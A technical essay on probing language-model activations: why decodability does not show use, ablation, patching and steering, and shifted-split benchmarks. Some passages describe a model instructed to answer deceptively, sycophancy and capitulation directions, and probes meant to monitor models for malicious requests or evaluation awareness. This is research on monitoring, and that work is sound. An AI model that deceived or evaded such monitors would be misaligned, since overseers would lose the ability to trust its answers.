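A probe may predict a property accurately on every new topic, and on every example where the property conflicts with a known shortcut, even if the model doesn't use the property. Shifted splits can't rule this out because they change the data used to train and test the probe, not what the model does with its activations.

### Why no split can show use

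A split only divides activations that the model has already computed, so later layers cannot affect the probe's score. Suppose models A and B are identical up to layer *l*, but the next layer uses the direction that encodes the property to produce the answer in A and does not use it in B. A probe at layer *l* has the same weights and the same score in both models, whether it is tested on random splits, crossed designs or new datasets. Those scores therefore cannot be used to distinguish A from B, even though the property affects the answer only in A.

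A low score is slightly more informative, since later layers can't get information from an activation that lacks it. But the activation may encode the property in a form that the probe can't read, or later layers may read the property from another token's activation.

### Properties that the training task never required

Networks encode some properties that they have no reason to use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs, about 70,000.

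Probes then predicted past or present tense from each network's sentence vectors, where guessing gives 50 percent. The verbs in the probes' test set did not occur in their training set, so a probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. The table shows probe accuracy in percent for two networks, one that adds up word vectors and one that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its internal states:

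| Network | Initial word vectors | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Pretrained | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Two-way reader | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Sum of word vectors | Random | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Two-way reader | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |

Making tense useless for the task had almost no effect on how well a probe could decode it. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which distinguish "walked" from "walks" before the network learns its task. When the summing network started from random word vectors and was trained on the full training set, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. Even then, the probe could decode tense above chance, and it did equally well after past-tense training.

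Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to predict whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe still detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when they gave the network a smaller internal vector, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need.

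These experiments show that a probe's ability to decode a property is no evidence that the training task required it. They don't quite show that the networks ignored tense. Training didn't reward using tense, but the encoded tense may still have influenced the answers to new sentences, and no experiment altered it to check. The rule that selected past-tense sentences matched the benchmark's tense labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably remained in the training data.

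### Removal, patching and steering

Testing use requires an intervention. There are three common kinds:

- Removal, or ablation, deletes part of the activation. To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from the activation *h*, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*.
- Patching replaces an activation with the one that the model computed at the same place for a different input. If the answer moves towards the answer for that other input, the patched activation affects it.
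- Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction, replacing *h* with *h* + *αu*, to see whether the output moves as predicted.

All three can change the output just by disrupting the model, so they need to be compared with a control intervention of similar size. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along a probe's direction before a model began its written reasoning often reversed its final yes-or-no answer. But steering in an unrelated direction also reversed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were reduced to guessing. Steering along the probe's direction consistently reversed more answers than steering in the unrelated direction, which is evidence that the model used the probe's direction.

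### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a removal test for grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The figures are percentages, apart from the number of directions:

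| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

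Part of speech passed this test of use. BERT lost 32 points after removing part of speech, compared with about 4 after removing random directions. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 at random was nearly as destructive.

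In these tests BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 percent. Accuracy fell most on words such as "the" and "and". It dropped from 82 to 17 percent on determiners, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In one case BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and in another "final" instead of "a". Removing information about phrase starts now lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. A claim that a model uses a property therefore has to specify the task, because a property can be useless for one task and slightly useful for another.

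A claim that the model uses a property also has to specify the layer. With the words visible, part of speech was decodable throughout BERT, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, the second-to-last. When it was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could largely recover it, with accuracy falling by only 6 to 13 points. Later layers had evidently rebuilt the property from what remained, so a small change in the output after an early removal would not show that BERT does not use it.

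### When removal damages something else

The usual objection to removal is that it may also take out information the researcher meant to leave. For example, removing the direction of the earlier two-feature probe, with weights proportional to (1, 5), turns every training activation (*y*, 5*y*) into (0, 0). If the model's answer depended only on the shortcut, 5*y*, this removal would destroy the answer, and the researcher might conclude that the model had used the property. This is a general worry because, by Kumar and colleagues' theorem, a probe often puts some weight on features other than the property.

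Removing random directions as a control can show whether removing too many dimensions causes damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with the original method and two that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94.1 percent.

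| Property | Repeated probing | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the results gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. The newer methods found an effect for all three, but the measured effects were much smaller. Removing the 12-class part of speech lowered performance by 32 points in the 2020 study, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. BERT seems fairly certain to use part of speech, but the estimate of how much it matters depends heavily on the method. Targeted removal is also more likely to do more damage than random removal when the method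 removes few directions. Twelve random directions probably carry little of BERT's information about anything, while directions that separate word classes may also carry other useful information.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for an intervention. It should be complete, fully changing or removing the intended property, and selective, leaving other properties alone. (This is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) The paper tests interventions on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb left blank. BERT has to choose "locks" or "lock" to agree with the subject, "boy", and the number of the nearby noun, "keys", should make no difference.

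Canby and colleagues used a separate set of probes to check whether the intervention had changed the subject's grammatical number without changing the other noun's. They trained these probes on data with a crossed design, in which the two nouns' numbers varied independently. Otherwise, a probe for the number of "boy" might have partly read the number of "keys" and given a misleading result about the intervention.

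Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the checking probe's probabilities and the ideal ones. For a change from singular to plural, the ideal is certainty in "plural". For a removal, it is an even split between singular and plural. At BERT's last layer, the repeated-probing method scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same classifiers, but pushes activations to the opposite value instead of erasing the value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. It also made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, whereas BERT had originally chosen the right one in 98.6 percent of sentences. This is strong evidence that BERT's last layer uses the encoded number.

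The low completeness of removal may be partly an artefact. Suppose that after a perfect removal the checking probe gives every sentence a 90 percent chance of being plural. Its output carries no information about the subject, but the formula gives a completeness of only 0.2 because the ideal is 50 percent. Canby and colleagues point out that the checking probes were not trained on erased activations, and that no English sentence has a subject without number. The checking probes are therefore also tested on shifted data. In earlier layers, nonlinear methods that changed the activation to encode the opposite value did best, but no method was reliable at every layer.

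### Counting objects by patching

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a plain background, which it did perfectly. The network divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each patch, plus one for a summary token that collects information from the whole image.

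They compared an image containing objects A and B with a copy from which they had deleted B. Then they moved activations from one run to the other, one layer at a time, and trained linear probes to predict the total count from each kind of token:

| Token | Layers | Count decodable? | Patching changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object A | Final | Above 90% | No |
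| Summary token | Middle | About 90% | No |
| Summary token | Final | About 90% | Yes |

The most surprising result came from the middle layers, where copying object A's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A appears in both images. A's activation must have contained something that depended on B, though not necessarily the count, since patching replaces the whole activation. When the source image had three objects, patching the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

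The term "weakly decodable" also needs some caution, because the probes had only about 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers. More data or a nonlinear probe might have recovered the count from the middle layers. The finding for the final layers is firmer, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the summary token alone. After the last layer, the object tokens can't affect the answer, however accurately a probe reads the count from them.

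Language models can also fail to use information that a probe finds. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models two labelled words separated by filler text and asked for the first. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually failed. On trials where it named a wrong word from the list, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent by chance. The decodable information did not determine the model's answer on these trials, but it may still have affected the output, for example by making the right word the model's second choice.

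### Features that the probe and the model share

A single probe direction can mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these parts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and used a truth probe built with the method from *Truth is Universal*. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, although only about 40 percent of the model's answers were correct.

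They broke each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of 16,384. They then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in each would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

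Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13 percent of the answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6 percent, and removing random features reversed 1 percent. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own score than the shared ones did. The gap in reversed answers between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features reversed 12.2 percent of the answers, compared with 8.5 percent for probe-only features and 1.0 percent for random ones.

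Ranking features by their effect on the output was not enough by itself, since the top 16 on that ranking reversed only 5.4 percent of answers. Choosing features by the probe's weights alone was also a poor method, but the weights may still help find what a model uses. Removing the probe's whole direction reversed 18.1 percent of answers, and a set of 16 features chosen by how much each contributed to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly a feature is active as well as its direction, reversed 17.6 percent.

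Most of the reversals went from "True" to "False". In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed in that direction and 4 in the other. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the reversal rates were 12 percent for "True" answers and 4 percent for "False" ones. This difference is much smaller than 86 to 4, which weakens Tiwari and colleagues' argument that the consistent direction is a sign that the features are causal. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so removing the features did not make the model more honest. The study shows that these features influence the answer in one layer of one model, but not that the model uses them to determine whether a statement is true.

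### Why the best probe may steer badly

Steering along a direction that decodes a property well often fails. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction for answer correctness, including using a probe's weights, and none consistently changed a model's success on new questions. Such a failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the property, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it.

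Suppose an activation has two numbers, *t* + *e* and *e*, where *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *e* is large and unrelated to truth. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first and recovers *t* exactly. But on average, true and false statements differ only in the first number. If later layers read only that number, the best steering direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) wastes part of the change on the second number, which is unrelated to truth.

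Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, testing directions that ranged from one that corrects for unrelated variation to the plain difference between averages. To compare them fairly, they adjusted the steering strength so that each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing.

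*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that could affect the model's output, which lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent and substantially improved steering. However, a decoding score above chance does not guarantee that a direction affects the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed one direction from each of three models, with decoding scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Even the lowest score was significantly better than chance, but only removing the direction with the highest score changed the model's behaviour, reducing the rate at which it reversed its answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score for such an effect.

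### Wide transfer and weak steering

Ying and colleagues tested whether a direction that works in many domains is more likely to be the one the model uses. They gave Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They steered the model along one general truth direction, which separated true from false across all their domains, and along 14 domain-specific directions. The specific directions, which they had extracted after removing the general ones, separated true from false in their own domains but did little better than chance elsewhere.

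Steering with the specific directions raised log *P*(right answer) − log *P*(wrong answer) by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 percent. Steering with the general direction lowered the log difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7 percent. The general direction had the widest reach but was worse at making the model favour the truth.

A change of −0.07 is at least as large as one of +0.05, so later layers did respond to the general direction, though not in the way its label would suggest. Ying and colleagues give the plausible explanation that all the questions were factual, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects were also small, and changed the model's confidence more than its answers. They show that a direction can transfer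 widely without being useful for steering, but they are too weak to rank the directions by how much the model uses them.

### Combining the two tests

A shifted split and an intervention answer different questions, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Changing the probe's direction changes the output as predicted | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe passes the shift | Good evidence that the model uses the property, or something the shift did not separate from it | The property is decodable, but the model may ignore it or read it from another direction |
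| Probe fails the shift | The model uses what the probe reads, which may be a shortcut or a form of the property specific to one domain | Little evidence either way. Another probe may find the property, and the model may use it |

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, provide examples for the top row. They looked for directions that encode the category an item belongs to, such as the country of a city. They learned how to find these directions on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. To test whether the model uses these directions, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became a more likely completion than "France".

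For organisations in Llama 3.2 3B, the directions identified the right category 96 percent of the time and the edits succeeded 75 percent. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80 and 12 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real edits succeeded 56 percent of the time and random edits of the same size succeeded 0.14 percent, so disruption can't explain the successes.

The Qwen result belongs in the top-right cell, but it doesn't show that Qwen makes no use of categories. Sakata and colleagues kept only items whose category the models could name correctly, so Qwen must have had the information in some usable form, and the edits evidently missed it. Decoding also carried over to new domains better than editing did. Replacing the separate maps for each domain and level with one general map lowered decoding accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 66 percent and the edit success rate from 56 to 36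 percent.

The specific truth directions found by Ying and colleagues belong in the bottom-left cell, because most of them steered the model towards right answers even though they failed in other domains. A probe that reads a shortcut would belong in the same cell if the model also relied on that shortcut. Without the shifted test, a researcher would see a high score and a successful intervention, and might wrongly conclude that the model uses the property.

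An intervention can have the same ambiguity as a probe if the researcher runs it only on data where two labels agree. In Jayabahu's game, suppose someone finds a direction on ally trials and pushes the activations towards 0 along it. The model should then tell the ally 0 whether the direction encodes the true bit or the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the model should lie and say 1 if the direction encodes the true bit, but say 0 if the direction encodes the prescribed answer. Running the intervention on both kinds of trial would test which of the two the direction encodes, and whether the model uses it.

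## What shifted splits cost compared with standard benchmarks

Researchers often use probes to compare many models on many properties, which requires using the same data, probe and split every time. Standard benchmarks provide all three. A researcher who switches to a shifted split can learn whether a probe relies on a shortcut, but loses some of this consistency and usually some precision.

### The Holmes benchmark

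Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) built *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 datasets, to test what language models encode about English. They first surveyed 274 probing studies published from 2015 to 2023. These studies covered 289 tasks and 161 language models, but only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Researchers had tried only three of the models on more than a fifth of the tasks, and only one task, part-of-speech tagging, on more than a fifth of the models. As a result, they could rarely compare scores across studies.

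Holmes trains a linear probe on the last layer of every model, repeating this five times with different random seeds. Scores vary little across seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. If a dataset has no split of its own, Holmes uses 70 percent of the examples for training, 10 percent for development and 20 percent for testing. A model's overall rank depends on how often it beats the other models. Waldis and colleagues also report selectivity and description length, though a simple shortcut can pass both checks.

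Running the full benchmark on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about eight days on one graphics processor, six to compute the activations and two to run the probes. A reduced version, FlashHolmes, keeps 1/32 of the training examples and needs about 3 percent of the computation. A model's rank on FlashHolmes is usually within one or two places of its rank on the full benchmark. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses FlashHolmes to compare small, large and compressed models.

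The procedure does not deliberately make test examples differ from training examples, which matters for one of the main results. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT, which process the whole sentence at once, won 52 percent of their comparisons. Decoders such as GPT-2, which process it from left to right, won 21 percent. Waldis and colleagues attribute the difference, which was largest for word forms and syntax, to the context that decoders lack.

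That explanation is equally consistent with the context-only hypothesis and with better grammar. In "flour the board", an encoder's activation for "flour" can contain the next word, "the". A decoder computes its activation for "flour" before it processes "the", so the activation can contain only a prediction of the next word. The encoder would therefore score higher even if the probes used only neighbouring words. A crossed design in which the next word did not predict the tag would show how much of the encoders' lead remained.

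Adding such a test to Holmes would take much less computing time than the original run. The activations already exist, and the control score comes from testing the standard probe on different examples, so each shift needs only one more round of probe training. Choosing the shifts would take far more work, because someone would have to identify a plausible shortcut for each of the 208 datasets.

### Newer benchmarks with shifted tests

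Several benchmarks from 2026 include shifted tests, mostly for probes meant to monitor language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to test probes that detect malicious requests. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on a random split, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and trained on the others. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time, so a probe could have used the source as a shortcut. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) also holds out one dataset at a time, and *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports separate scores for familiar data, new data on the same task and new tasks.

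*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbeDrift, the benchmark that goes furthest in standardising the shifts. It tests probes that predict how reliable a model's answer is, and has fixed training and test sets for five settings. Every probe trains on 1,800 examples. A probe scores 1 if it ranks answers by quality as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on three short-answer question sets. The last column is a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gave to its own answer.

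| Training data | Probe on middle layer | Probe on final layer | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

A standard benchmark would produce only the first row, where the middle-layer probe beats the baseline and the final-layer probe is close behind. In every other row, both probes do much worse than the baseline.

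The settings do not rank neatly from easy to hard. The middle-layer probe did better after training on several datasets from a different task than after training on one dataset from the same task, so variety in the training data seems to matter as well as similarity to the test data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts combine several factors, including answer length and task difficulty.

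### False positives and false negatives

A random split risks a false positive, in which a probe passes by using a shortcut. A shifted split reduces that risk but makes false negatives more likely. Stacey and colleagues found signs of false negatives in their own results. When they trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes still worked well, so the activations still contained the information.

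The labels can also make a probe look worse than it is. On three datasets with longer outputs (two of news summaries and one of biomedical questions), Stacey and colleagues labeled the outputs in two ways, with an automatic measure of factual consistency and with a language model as judge. When they trained the middle-layer probe without the test dataset, it kept only 9 percent of its original score under the first set of labels but 42 percent under the second.

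The better choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Someone who wants to claim that a model represents grammar should worry more about false positives. False negatives matter more when the aim is to show that a model lacks some information, and a failed shifted test is very weak evidence of that.

### Training size, missing labels and class balance

Shifting the data can change the training set in ways unrelated to the shortcut. It can halve the number of examples or remove some labels, as probably happened when Kunz and Kuhlmann trained only on neighbouring words. Matching the size of the training sets, as in ProbeDrift, corrects for the lost examples but not for the missing labels.

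Leaving out a dataset can also change the class balance of the training data, as Fomin's benchmark shows. After merging two of the datasets, Fomin had six with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both. Malicious prompts made up 47 percent of the whole benchmark, but leaving out an all-malicious dataset of 10,000 prompts would lower their share of the training data to about 41 percent. Fomin compensated by giving both classes equal total weight.

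The test set is harder to repair. If every held-out prompt is malicious, AUROC can't be calculated because there are no benign prompts to compare against, and a probe that labels everything malicious is 100 percent accurate. Fomin's figure of 0.912 therefore pools the held-out predictions for all the datasets. But each dataset had its own probe, and different probes' scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6, while another gives a malicious prompt 0.5 and a benign one 0.2. Both rank their own prompts perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the second probe's malicious prompt scores below the first probe's benign one.

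This problem probably doesn't explain most of Fomin's result. On five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt in reasonable proportions, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was left out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* avoids pooling in a different way, by comparing the malicious prompts in each of nine datasets with one shared set of benign prompts.

### The analyst's choice of shift

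Two researchers who use random splits of the same dataset will get similar scores, but two who use shifted splits may not, because each has to decide what to shift and by how much. Stacey and colleagues surveyed studies of uncertainty probes published since 2024 and found that no two used the same combination of shifted test sets. More than half of the studies tested only one type of shift.

The best design for a probe can also depend on the shift. On one of Fomin's held-out datasets, a probe that read the last token of the user's message classified 43 percent of prompts correctly, while one that read the last token before the model's reply classified 65 percent correctly. On another, the probe that read the user's last token scored 71 percent and the other scored 29 percent. A researcher who picks the position after seeing these results has used the held-out data to design the probe, so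 its score on that data no longer measures performance on unfamiliar data.

### Fewer test items and wider margins

Counterexamples to a shortcut are often rare, so a test set made up of them is small. If a probe has accuracy *p* on *n* independent test items, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Test items | Margin at 80 percent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 150 | ±6.4 points |
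| 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,500 | ±2.0 points |
| 20,000 | ±0.6 points |

If only 150 of 20,000 test items contradict a shortcut, testing on those alone makes the margin of error more than eleven times as wide. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on 300 shifted examples, created by changes such as translating the text into another language. A difference of two or three points on a test of that size could easily be due to chance.

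Comparing two probes on the same items helps somewhat, because the items on which they agree can be ignored, as in McNemar's test. Suppose a control probe and a shifted probe are tested on the same 150 items. Only the control is right on 16 items, and only the shifted probe is right on 8. The control leads by 5.3 percentage points, but if the probes were equally good, a division at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur about 15 percent of the time.

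The formula also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because words from the same document are not independent and retraining the probe can change its score. Stacey and colleagues trained a final-layer probe with five random seeds and tested it on science questions. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.03 with training data from the same dataset and 0.18 with training data from a different task. The single run used for their main results scored −0.33, which looks like a reversed ranking, but the average of the five runs was −0.02, or about chance.

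### The dispute over random splits

Language processing researchers also disagree about splits when they only want to know which system is better. For years, they compared part-of-speech taggers on one fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) reran six published taggers on that split and on twenty random ones.

The Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than the LAPOS tagger on the fixed split (97.35 against 97.22 percent), but on only one of the random splits. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was never significantly better, and it was less accurate than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick argue that researchers may have fitted their systems to the quirks of the fixed split, and recommend repeated random splits with significance tests.

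They also found slightly higher scores on the random splits, and suggest that shuffling individual sentences is the reason. In the fixed split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article but only once in the test set. A random split would usually put sentences from that article in both the training and test sets.

Anders Søgaard and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits make systems look better than they are. They compared three ways of splitting a dataset against testing on a new sample of similar text. They used ordinary random splits, length splits that put roughly the longest 10 percent of sentences in the test set, and adversarial splits meant to make the training and test sets as different as possible.

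The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between the training and test sets as the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. Finding the split with the greatest distance would take too long, so the experiments used an approximation. Each split started from a random example and put its nearest neighbours in the test set, which made the test set a cluster of similar examples. The remaining examples formed the training set. Results were averaged over five splits with different starting points.

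The scores are error reductions, (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *p* is the system's accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no better than guessing. These are the results for the five classification tasks, of which word content and swapped words are probing tasks on BERT's sentence vectors:

| Task | Random | Length | Adversarial | New sample |
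|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word content | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Emoji | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News category | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits gave scores that were too high on all five tasks, and on the study's two others (writing headlines and estimating translation quality). They could also produce wrong rankings. Removing one component from the tagger lowered its random-split score from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

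Across the seven tasks, the average squared difference from the new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. Almost all of the adversarial splits' advantage over random splits in this average comes from the two probing tasks.

Even for probes, the biased splits did not give reliable estimates. Both somewhat underestimated performance on word content and greatly overestimated it on swapped words, where a probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have changed places. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered sentences, the swapped-word scores correspond to an accuracy of about 90 percent on random splits, 85 percent on adversarial splits and 73 percent on the new sample. The original sentences and the new sample came from different collections of books, so a difference in prose style may explain some of the drop.

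The score for word content depended heavily on the split. It was 0.554 when Søgaard and colleagues held out sentences of randomly chosen lengths, 0.339 when they held out sentences with rare words, and 0.232 when they held out the longest ones.

Neither random nor adversarial splits show what information a probe uses. Repeated random splits test whether one system reliably beats another within a collection of text, and new samples test whether it still works outside that collection. An adversarial split, like a move to a new dataset, can lower the score without identifying the cause.

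### Worst cases that never happen

A split designed to be as hard as possible may not match any situation in which the probe would be used. For example, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a classifier that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, since doctors test sick patients more often. If testing can change without limit, the classifier does worst at a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

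Thams and colleagues instead limit how far each testing probability can move. They add a number δ to the log-odds of testing, with separate values for healthy and sick patients, and look for the worst case within a plausible range of δ. If doctors test 20 percent of healthy patients and 70 percent of sick ones, raising the log-odds by 1 for healthy patients and lowering them by 1 for sick patients changes those rates to about 40 and 46 percent. These new rates would still hurt the classifier, but a real hospital might have them.

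The objection is a good one when the score is meant to predict performance in use, but weaker when the purpose is to find out what information a probe uses. A test made up entirely of words with unusual tags is unlike any ordinary text, but it can still show that a probe depends on word identity.

Success on an artificial shift is also weak evidence of success on natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that made image classifiers more robust to artificial changes gave little or no consistent improvement on shifts that arose in real data. Probes intended as monitors therefore need to be tested on the kind of data they are expected to monitor, such as the long conversations in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

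### A reporting protocol

A study can keep much of the value of a standard benchmark by reporting four scores, which together need three probes:

| Score | Training examples | Test examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random sample of all examples | Random sample of all examples | Compare models and check that the property is decodable in this dataset |
| Control | Same probe as above | Shifted examples only | Measure how hard the shifted examples are for an ordinary probe |
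| Shifted | Unshifted examples only | Same shifted examples | Test whether what the probe learned carries over |
| Joint | Equal numbers of unshifted and shifted examples | New examples of both kinds, scored separately | Check whether a low shifted score is a false negative |

All three probes should train on the same number of examples, even if that requires discarding some of the standard probe's data. The study should also list how many training examples each probe had for each label. If a label is missing from the unshifted examples, the study should score its test items separately. Margins of error should include the variation between random seeds.

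Researchers should choose several shifts before looking at the results. If a probe is equally good on ten shifts and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. Gorman and Bedrick dealt with this problem by using a stricter threshold for each test. With ten tests, the usual correction lowers the threshold from 5 to 0.5 percent. Stacey and colleagues recommend including both a small shift and a large one, and reusing test sets from earlier studies, which would make results easier to compare.

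Testing a probe on a single shift can give a misleadingly good result. Devbunova's paired probe, trained on all four combinations of format and context, could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use at every layer tested. But when Devbunova tried it on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to evaluate models, it classified every prompt as ordinary use, as the standard probe did.

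The joint probe is most useful when the control and shifted scores are both low. Suppose they are 65 and 60 percent, and the joint probe scores 88 percent on the same shifted examples. The property is then decodable in those examples, and the ordinary training data probably contained too few of them for the control probe to learn from. If the joint probe also scores about 60 percent, the shifted examples may be mislabelled or ambiguous, or their activations may not encode the property in a form this kind of probe can decode.
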